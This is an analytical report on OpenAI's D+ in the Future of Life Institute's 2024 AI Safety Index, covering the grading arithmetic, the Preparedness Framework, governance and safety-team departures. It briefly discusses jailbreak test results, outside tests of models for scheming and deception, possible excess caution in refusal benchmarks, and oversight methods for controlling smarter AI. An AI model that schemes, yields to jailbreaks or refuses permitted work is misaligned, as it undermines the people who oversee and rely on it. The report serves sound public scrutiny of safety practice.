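# OpenAI's D+ in the Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index

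## How the index worked and how OpenAI's score was made up

The AI Safety Index is a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, came out on 11 December 2024. In it, a panel of seven outside experts gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a D+. The grade was based on a score of 1.32 on the American grade-point scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. OpenAI came third of six companies, behind Anthropic, which got the highest grade, a C (2.13), and Google DeepMind, which also got a D+ (1.55).

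The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. In the press release *AI Safety Index Released*, Hardin (2024) quotes Tegmark on the index's purpose, which was to "give the public a clear picture of where these AI labs stand". FLI also wanted to change what the companies do by publicly praising good practice and naming gaps. On its results page, *AI Safety Index* (2024), FLI adds that it hopes to help people tell real safety measures from "empty claims".

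### The companies and the panel

FLI picked companies it expected to build the most powerful models by 2025: OpenAI; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company. It also included Zhipu AI, a Chinese firm, so that the list would not be purely Western. OpenAI's flagship at the time, o1-preview, had the highest score of the six on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes (1300, against 1284 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). FLI told the panel that stronger models probably carry more risk and that industry leaders should therefore meet a higher standard, so by that reasoning OpenAI should have met the highest.

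Tegmark invited the seven panellists, who volunteered their time. The best known were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. David Krueger, also at Montréal, works on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal runs a lab on ecological risk and responsible AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon is a philosopher who had earlier spent time at Google and DeepMind. Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

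FLI favoured academics and nonprofit leaders for the panel to limit conflicts of interest with industry, but some panelists had institutional ties to one another. Krueger and Maharaj were both core members of Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded, and Krueger also belonged to the Berkeley center that Russell directs.

### From evidence to grades

FLI began with 42 indicators, which are items of evidence about a company, such as whether it pays outsiders to find flaws in its models or who sits on its board. FLI sorted the indicators into six domains and defined the grades A, B, C, D and F for each. The definitions of a D are the most relevant to OpenAI because most of its grades were near a D.

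| Domain | Indicators | Subject | What a D means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Assessments too weak to gauge the risk |
| Current harms | 9 | Behaviour of today's products, privacy, carbon footprint | Minimal efforts, insufficient protection |
| Safety frameworks | 8 | Written policies for catastrophic risks | Framework might protect society, or is still unpublished |
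| Existential safety strategy | 4 | Plans for controlling AI far more capable than people | Strategy might reduce some large risks |
| Governance and accountability | 10 | Company structure, leadership, whistleblowers | Minimal efforts toward responsible governance |
| Transparency and communication | 5 | Lobbying, public statements on risk, disclosure | Opposes safety regulation, does not acknowledge catastrophic risks |

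FLI kept only indicators for which it found conclusive evidence of a difference between companies.

FLI collected evidence from 14 May to 27 November 2024. Most of it came from public research papers, company policies, news articles and industry reports. FLI also sent the companies an 85-question survey. OpenAI declined to answer it, which lowered its transparency grade.

FLI then compiled the evidence into grading sheets, each covering one domain. Each sheet listed the facts for each company, with links to the sources, and defined the letter grades. The panellists received the sheets after 27 November and FLI published the index on 11 December, so they had at most two weeks. FLI asked each panellist for a letter grade, a short justification and suggestions for improvement.

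The letters were supposed to be absolute. A panellist was to hold OpenAI against the written definitions, and not simply decide whether it was better or worse than Google DeepMind. (FLI also coloured some cells in the sheets to mark the best and worst performers, which can't have helped.)

Each panellist read the sheet, weighed the indicators as he or she saw fit, and gave each company a single letter grade for the whole domain, without scoring the 42 indicators individually. Panellists could also draw on things they knew that the sheet left out. So no formula links a particular fact about OpenAI, such as the lack of a reward scheme for finding model flaws, to a particular number of lost points. A reader can check the evidence and the averaging, but the grades themselves were the panellists' judgement.

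Not every panellist graded every domain. FLI chose one subset of the panel to grade existential safety strategy and another to grade current harms, based on their expertise. It invited all seven to grade the other four domains, but some graded only those they knew best. Every domain had at least four graders. FLI published each domain's average grade and a summary of the comments, but not the individual grades, so readers can't tell how far the panellists disagreed about OpenAI.

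The grade definitions are also much stricter in some domains than in others. A company earns a C in risk assessment for a serious effort with notable limitations. A C in existential safety strategy requires a plan that will probably prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and the panel thought no company had an adequate one. The low scores in that domain, where Anthropic's 1.57 was the highest, are partly due to this stricter standard.

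### The scorecard and the arithmetic

These are the grades, with the average score in brackets:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | B- (2.83) | D+ (1.67) | D+ (1.57) | C+ (2.42) | D+ (1.63) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.50) | D- (0.80) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.68) | D (1.13) |
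| **OpenAI** | **D+ (1.32)** | **C (2.10)** | **D+ (1.68)** | **D- (0.90)** | **D- (0.93)** | **D+ (1.43)** | **D- (0.88)** |
| Zhipu AI | D (1.11) | D+ (1.55) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.35) | F (0.00) | D (1.18) | C (2.17) |
| x.AI | D- (0.75) | F (0.00) | D (1.00) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) | F (0.57) | C (2.23) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D+ (1.50) | D (1.18) | F (0.35) | F (0.17) | D- (0.80) | F (0.00) |

OpenAI's best domain was risk assessment, where it tied with Google DeepMind for second place. Its worst was transparency, where it beat only Meta.

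FLI does not state how it got from six domain scores to one overall score, but for OpenAI a plain average does it:

(2.10 + 1.68 + 0.90 + 0.93 + 1.43 + 0.88) / 6 = 7.92 / 6 = 1.32

The same calculation gives the published scores for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and x.AI. It gives 1.125 for Zhipu AI and 0.667 for Meta, slightly above their published scores of 1.11 and 0.65. Rounding in the domain scores is too small to explain either difference, but neither affects OpenAI's score.

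In a plain average, each domain counts for a sixth regardless of how many indicators it has, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on governance. OpenAI's score also depended heavily on its one good mark, in risk assessment. Its other five domains average 1.16, which is a D.

FLI lists the value of each letter (D+ is 1.3, C- is 1.7) but doesn't explain how it grades scores that fall in between, such as OpenAI's 1.32. It seems to give each score the highest letter whose value it reaches, which makes 1.32 a D+. Anthropic's 2.67 in risk assessment, for example, got a C+ even though it was just short of 2.7, the value of a B-. This rule is an inference from the table, but it fits all 42 published letters.

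Under that rule, a D+ covers scores from 1.3 up to 1.7, so OpenAI was 0.02 above a D. That margin equals 0.12 points summed over the six domains. If two graders in a domain with four had each marked OpenAI one step lower, its overall grade would have dropped to a D.

The rule is also why OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same letter grade. If FLI had rounded each score to the *nearest* letter, OpenAI would still have a D+, but Google DeepMind's 1.55 would have become a C-. Four of OpenAI's six domain grades would also have gone up a step, including all three of its D-minuses.

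The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later issued a corrected version of its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The corrected version is dated 27 May 2025, although its cover still has the December date. OpenAI's scores and everything else about the company, including the panel's comments, stayed the same. A sentence on carbon offsets that had credited "Meta and Meta" now credits Anthropic and Meta. The other differences are an extra line in the table of contents and a back cover.

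### Where OpenAI lost ground

Subtracting OpenAI's domain scores from those of the two companies above it shows where the gaps come from.

| Domain | Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Current harms | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Safety frameworks | -0.10 | 0.77 |
| Existential safety strategy | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.25 | 0.99 |
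| Transparency and communication | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Sum** | **1.39** | **4.87** |

Most of Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI comes from current harms, which account for 0.82 of the 1.39 points between them, or 59%. Governance and transparency add 0.25 each, and existential safety adds 0.17. The two companies scored the same on risk assessment, and OpenAI was ahead by 0.10 on safety frameworks, a difference so small that one panellist could have produced it. Without current harms, Google DeepMind averages 1.36 and OpenAI 1.25 over the remaining five domains, which halves the gap between their averages. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are results from safety benchmarks and from tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI therefore ranks below Google DeepMind largely because of the domain with the most test results,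 and much less because of differences in how the two companies plan for catastrophe or govern themselves.

Anthropic outscored OpenAI in every domain. Its smallest margin, 0.57 in risk assessment, was larger than any of Google DeepMind's except the one in current harms. Anthropic's largest margins were in current harms (1.15) and governance (0.99), which together account for 44% of the overall gap. If OpenAI had matched Anthropic in both, its overall score would have risen to 1.68, still a D+.

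Zhipu AI, the next company below OpenAI, was 1.17 points behind when the six domain scores are added up. It scored lower in five domains but 1.29 points higher on transparency. OpenAI might have lost third place under a bonus that FLI planned and then dropped. FLI had planned to give the smaller firms, x.AI and Zhipu AI, an extra third of a grade step, as stated in the grading sheets, on the principle that leading companies should meet a higher standard. It gave simplicity as the reason for dropping the bonus and wrote that this did not affect the ranking. That is true if a third of a step means about a tenth of a point. Elsewhere in the same report, however, FLI describes the bonus as a third of a *point*, which would have raised Zhipu AI's overall score to 1.44 and put OpenAI fourth.

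## What the panel made of OpenAI's testing, Preparedness Framework and long-term plans

### Risk assessment (C)

OpenAI earned its C for testing o1-preview for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In the grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute credits the company with testing persuasion and whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also published results for the model without its safeguards. A test of the finished product may show only that the model refuses to help, and reveal little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals. OpenAI's tests of autonomy, the ability to act without human direction, were weaker and consisted mostly of ordinary coding tasks.

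The panel singled out OpenAI's "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. In one, 44 experts with PhDs compared o1-preview's long answers on biological risks with answers other experts had written using Google. In another, six biologists used o1-preview on such questions for a week and reported their impressions. OpenAI also collected 3,000 ratings of arguments written by AI and by people.

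These studies don't strictly measure uplift, because the 44 experts judged finished answers and the sheet lists no control group for the six biologists. Anthropic had run a smaller but better controlled trial, in which 30 people answered harmful biological questions with Claude, with a version of Claude without safety training, or with Google alone. One panellist wanted larger and broader uplift studies.

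The panel also praised OpenAI's deception tests. Much of that credit belongs to Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for scheming, since the sheet lists no scheming tests by OpenAI itself. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested what o1-preview could do autonomously. OpenAI gave outside testers access for several weeks and published the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

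OpenAI had no bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws) for its models. The panel contrasted this with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although their schemes were fairly limited. Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work across many topics, but it closed applications in August 2024. Google's scheme excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, mentions public bug bounties, but for cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

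OpenAI lost some credit because of timing. The panel commended Anthropic for letting the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, test its models before release. For OpenAI, the sheet lists only an agreement to share future models with the US institute. The two institutes did test the full o1 model before its release on 5 December 2024, but they published their findings on 18 December, three weeks after FLI had stopped collecting evidence.

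In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 performed about as well as o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except in cryptography, where it did better. It solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best of the other models, and the three challenges that only o1 solved all involved cryptography. It did worse on the UK institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks (36% against 46%) and software engineering tasks (50% against 67%). The institutes tested a version that had trouble using software tools, so these figures may understate what o1 could do. If they had published earlier, the evaluation would have helped OpenAI's case on outside testing, but it would have told the panel little about safeguards because it covered only the model's abilities.

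### Current harms (D+)

OpenAI did much worse on the behaviour of its products. Three of the four benchmarks in this domain went badly for it:

| Test | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024, average refusal rate | 0.630 | 0.927 | 0.822 | 0.587 |
| Scale's robustness test, violations | 67 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
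| Gray Swan arena, successful jailbreaks | 61 of 1,470 (4.1%) | 43 of 2,780 (1.5%) | 41 of 3,051 (1.3%) | 50 of 2,575 (1.9%) |

AIR-Bench, from Stanford, has 5,694 tests covering 314 types of risk. It scores how often a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1. Part of Claude's lead could therefore come from excess caution, but the score alone isn't enough to determine how much.

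The other two tests are harder to dismiss because they count attacks that worked. In Gray Swan's arena, where people try to jailbreak models, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded at more than twice the rate of those on Llama and three times the rate of those on Gemini. The gap with Llama is almost four standard errors, which is far too large to be chance if the attempts were independent. They probably weren't entirely independent, since people reuse tricks that work. On the test by Scale, an AI data company, GPT-4o had at least four times as many violations as any of its three rivals.

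But all three results are for the wrong model. The sheet lists o1-preview as OpenAI's flagship, yet the tests used GPT-4o, an older model. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the tests used the flagships listed in the sheet. The panel was relying on figures for GPT-4o when it wrote that OpenAI's models were "particularly vulnerable" to jailbreaks.

Only the fourth benchmark, TrustLLM, used o1-preview, which came fourth of six with an average score of 0.722. Claude came first with 0.757. On safety, o1-preview scored 0.765, marginally ahead of Claude (0.761) and behind Gemini (0.803). TrustLLM covers much more than jailbreaks, so these scores don't show that o1-preview would have resisted the attacks that worked on GPT-4o. The panel had no jailbreak figures for o1-preview, the model it was supposed to be grading.

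FLI has a reasonable defence, because GPT-4o was still on sale and this domain covers the harm that a company's products can do now. The mismatch also can't have changed OpenAI's overall grade by much. If the panel had given OpenAI Google DeepMind's 2.50 in this domain, OpenAI's overall score would have risen from 1.32 to 1.46, which is still a D+ and third place.

The D+ reflected OpenAI's practices as well as its benchmark results. By default, OpenAI trained its models on conversations from the free and Plus versions of ChatGPT, but not on those of business customers. Anthropic and Zhipu AI didn't train on users' conversations by default. OpenAI labelled its AI-generated images with metadata that is easy to remove, whereas Google embedded an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-4o (train it further on their own data), which can weaken a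 model's safeguards. Google allowed the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Anthropic allowed it only for a smaller model.

### The Preparedness Framework (D-)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is the policy that the panel graded. It deals with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defines as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI rates each model in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. There are four levels in each. For the two categories that turned out to matter for o1-preview, they are roughly as follows:

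| Level | CBRN weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks or a search engine | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed |
| High | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or experts develop a new one | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
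| Critical | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do the whole job itself | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interest |

OpenAI gives each model a pre-mitigation risk rating by testing versions without safeguards, including some trained specifically for the misuse in question. It runs the same tests with safeguards in place to give a post-mitigation rating. OpenAI may release a model only if its post-mitigation risk is "medium" or below, and may develop it further only if that risk is "high" or below. If the pre-mitigation rating is "high", OpenAI must also tighten security to prevent theft of the model.

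The Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff. The group's chair sends recommendations to the chief executive, who makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, after consulting the board, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster".

The sheet reports that the Safety Advisory Group rated o1-preview "medium" for CBRN and for persuasion, both before and after mitigation. Under the framework's definitions, the CBRN rating means the model could help an expert create a known threat, but not someone with only basic training. OpenAI could release the model because neither rating was above "medium" after mitigation. If either had been "high", OpenAI would have had to hold the model back until its safeguards brought the rating down. It also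 didn't have to tighten security, because neither rating was "high" before mitigation.

OpenAI could release o1-preview because the model wasn't capable enough for the framework to block it. The decision didn't depend on the safeguards, which made no difference to the model's ratings in these two categories. So by the time the panel gave its grade, the release had not tested the framework's most important promise, that OpenAI will hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards work.

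The panel mainly objected that outsiders couldn't tell from OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework whether it would work. OpenAI's document supports this objection. OpenAI never explains how to measure a "country-wide change agent", and its sample scorecard has "X%" where the pass marks should be. OpenAI itself called its thresholds "speculative", though some are fairly concrete, such as the "medium" level in cybersecurity, where a model might more than double the speed of a skilled attacker.

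The panel also found that no company had properly defined when it would pause. OpenAI did commit to stopping at certain risk levels, but it called a pause the "last resort", exempted "safety-enhancing" development, and allowed other work to continue if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. It also counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible mitigation, so a "high"-risk model could still reach some customers.

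Several panellists argued that without strong external review, nobody can trust a company to report its own risk levels accurately. OpenAI's promises on this point were better than its grade suggests. It said that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its test results and safeguards, either by reproducing the findings or by checking the methods. Anthropic, which led this domain, promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. OpenAI's audits went further on paper, but it set no schedule for them and left the timing to the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board. One of its example scenarios includes an audit only if the company can find suitable auditors.

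The rest of OpenAI's case is also decent. It had set separate limits for release and for further development. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the beta, welcomed this. OpenAI had also published its scorecards and given the board a veto. Google DeepMind, by comparison, was still aiming to implement its framework by early 2025.

By the written definitions, a plain D looks more accurate than a D-. A D required only that a framework "might" protect society, and a rule that blocks release at "high" risk might well do that if OpenAI followed it. A C would have been hard to justify, because it requires a framework that will *probably* work. But OpenAI averaged 0.90, so at least one panellist graded it below a plain D, even though an F is reserved for a company with no plan or a framework that cannot prevent unacceptable risk. The panel didn't follow the definitions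 for Meta, x.AI and Zhipu AI either. All three had pledged to write frameworks and still got an F, although a D was open to companies that hadn't published one.

### What became of the framework

OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI dropped persuasion, one of the two categories in which it had rated o1-preview "medium", because persuasion did not meet the new criteria for severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

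OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational role. A model that reaches "high" now needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by re-running the ability tests on the protected model, an approach it called "flawed". Instead, staff write a separate report on how well each safeguard works.

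The revision addresses some of the panel's objections but strengthens others. It is more detailed, with explicit criteria for choosing risks and several pages of example safeguards. Its stopping rule is also blunter, and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level. But the revision makes outside checks optional, replacing the promised audits with independent evaluations that OpenAI undertook to arrange if it thinks a release warrants them and "when available and feasible".

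OpenAI also added a clause about competitors that was not in the beta. If another developer releases a system with high or critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantial, but for most of them, OpenAI itself decides whether it has complied.

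Outside reviewers were divided on the new Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the new version "clearly better" in structure but "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI never states how confident it must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the removal of persuasion from the framework. OpenAI had argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. The review replies that society has no defence against a model that can talk almost anyone into anything, so OpenAI should watch for that ability long before it appears.

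In July 2026 a new panel, with some of the same members, graded OpenAI's framework a C+. That edition of the index found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. For OpenAI, one panellist cited the framework's clause about competitors. The two versions of the framework support this finding, though OpenAI added a firmer halt rule at the same time. The panel also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a power that dates from the beta version.

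The halt rule was tested in practice a few weeks later, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls, rather than all development, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

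Whether this broke the framework depends on how you read it. OpenAI hadn't determined that Astra was at the critical level, only that it might be. It could also argue that its new controls were the missing safeguards, though it didn't say they met a critical standard. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it hadn't. The 2024 panel had complained that the conditions for pausing were too vague, and in the Astra case OpenAI's rule didn't make clear whether it had to stop.

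OpenAI published a companion document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The companion covers "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped. By 18 August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI cites Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as signs of growing risk.

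### Existential safety strategy (D-)

The Preparedness Framework is meant to identify dangerous models and withhold them. In the existential safety domain, the panel asked how OpenAI would keep control of any AI it built that was far more capable than people. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

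The main evidence was a 2023 blog post of about 1,700 words, "Planning for AGI and beyond". In it OpenAI says it wants people to share the benefits of AGI widely, releasing weaker systems first lets everyone learn from mistakes, and slower progress would be easier to make safe. The panel found these principles reasonable but did not accept them as a plan. The passages in the Future of Life Institute's sheet show why. For example, OpenAI writes that developers may need to slow down at "critical junctures", but it doesn't say in those passages what would count as one or what it would do if its rivals carried on. It also says it will need to develop new methods for the central technical problem.

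Anthropic's equivalent was almost four times as long and covered what the company should do if the problem proved easy, hard or impossible. If it proved impossible, Anthropic said it would push for a halt to AI progress. The panel still thought the approach was unlikely to prevent the main risks and gave it a D+.

OpenAI's most developed technical idea was scalable oversight, using AI to help people check AI. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of which answers are good. That stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge, so a second AI points out errors to help the human decide. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in May 2024, had planned to build an automated researcher, about as capable as a human one, to work on controlling smarter systems. It also intended to train misaligned models deliberately, to test whether its methods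 would detect them.

The panel thought that scalable oversight might work but was too undeveloped to rely on. One difficulty is that the human checker has to trust the AI assistant, which may have its own blind spots. Google DeepMind's safety researchers, who were working on the same idea, wrote that even perfect oversight of this kind might not be enough, because a model can behave differently in situations unlike those in its training.

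OpenAI's score of 0.93 is close to a D, the grade for a strategy that might reduce some large risks. That seems about right for a company that did serious research but had no overall plan for it. In July 2026 the new panel raised the grade to a D+ but still found that OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had "no explicit safety strategy".

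## What the panel made of OpenAI's governance, departures and lobbying

### Governance (D+)

In the governance domain, the panel judged whether OpenAI's structure and leadership would let it put safety ahead of profit.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit kept control, and the subsidiary had a legal duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the cap, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was low enough to limit returns in practice.

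The board, most of whose members were independent, also had unusual powers. It could veto releases and decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in exchange for a share of the profits and access to OpenAI's technology, but the deal excluded AGI. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to AGI by declaring that OpenAI had built it.

The panel praised OpenAI's original governance structure but worried about how it was changing. In autumn 2024 the board was considering turning OpenAI into a for-profit public-benefit corporation, which must weigh the public good as well as profit, and giving its chief executive, Sam Altman, a stake. Altman's only financial interest at the time was indirect, through an investment fund. A large stake would have given him a personal reason to favour launching new models.

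The legal form can't have been the problem, because Anthropic, which had the best governance score, and x.AI, which had the worst, were both public-benefit corporations. The difference is who controls the board. At Anthropic, a trust of five people with no financial stake picks a growing share of the directors. For OpenAI, the important question was whether the nonprofit would keep control after a conversion, which the board hadn't settled in November 2024.

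The nonprofit board had also been unable to enforce its control over OpenAI in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later accused him of withholding information and in some cases "outright lying to the board". An independent investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

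The governance structure that the panel commended was weaker in practice than on paper. The board had the legal power to fire Altman as chief executive, but it couldn't uphold its decision to do so against the wishes of OpenAI's employees, whether or not the decision was right.

The Future of Life Institute also listed OpenAI's other safeguards for the panel. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversaw launches and received briefings on the Preparedness tests. OpenAI had announced a whistleblower hotline. It also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of models above a certain capability level, although Microsoft admitted to running a trial of GPT-4 without waiting for approval. OpenAI's board was more independent than Anthropic's, which had only one independent director out of four.

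These arrangements are hard to describe as "minimal efforts", the definition of a D. If the panel had graded only the structure that existed in November 2024, a C would have been defensible. But it also considered where OpenAI seemed to be going and how the company had treated its safety staff, and the evidence on both was worse.

### The departures

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never got anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips.

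It is less clear that OpenAI had broken its pledge by then. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. A later *New Yorker* investigation, as summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1–2%, which would fit the last reading. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, before the later years in which the rest might have come.

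Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, later wrote that he "deeply regretted" it, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. He announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" the next day and explained why on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as saying that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his disagreement with the leadership over priorities had reached a "breaking point". He also said that his team had struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

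Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of models in development much more than theoretical work for more powerful future models. That position is coherent, and many engineers would share it, but OpenAI had said when it launched Superalignment that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI, and testing current models doesn't obviously provide one.

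The grading sheet's figure of 14 out of 30 AGI safety researchers leaving OpenAI in 2024 comes from one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He told Goldman, for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and about 16 were left. Both numbers are approximate, and Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, decided who counted as an AGI safety researcher. He also acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

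Still, Goldman names ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. For comparison, Google DeepMind's existential risk team reported 30 to 50 staff, although the two companies may not have counted the same kinds of jobs.

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised it on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, announced this on 23 October 2024, along with his own departure. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, as Quartz reported, and the other members moved to various teams.

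Brundage's exit is weaker evidence against OpenAI than Leike's. According to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024), he thought his research would have more impact outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done what he came to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. But he added, in a passage quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different question.

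The panel may have counted the departures twice. FLI listed Kokotajlo's figure and the end of AGI Readiness under existential safety, the compute pledge and the exits of Sutskever and Leike under governance, and the end of Superalignment under both. This is partly justified, because losing researchers weakens the research, and abandoning a public pledge is a governance failure even if nobody leaves. The effect on the overall grade is small. If the departures lowered OpenAI's score by a third of a point in each domain, ignoring them in one would raise its overall score by about 0.06, to 1.38, which is still a D+.

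### Exit agreements and military work

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

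Altman apologised in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision for doing so should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". The grading sheet cites leaked paperwork with his signature on it. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process and released former employees from theirs.

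In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from warning about AI risks (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). On 1 August, US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the non-disclosure agreements might be stifling disclosures to the government.

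This is some of the best evidence in the governance sheet, because OpenAI admitted the central facts. It also affects how much weight to give the departures. The old terms were still in place when Sutskever left and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A friendly farewell from anyone leaving then is weak evidence of what they thought. Brundage left five months after OpenAI dropped the terms, so his mild explanation is easier to take at face value.

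OpenAI's reversal counts in its favour, though it came only after a journalist exposed the practice. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and was removing them, but FLI's evidence doesn't suggest that Anthropic tied them to equity people had already earned.

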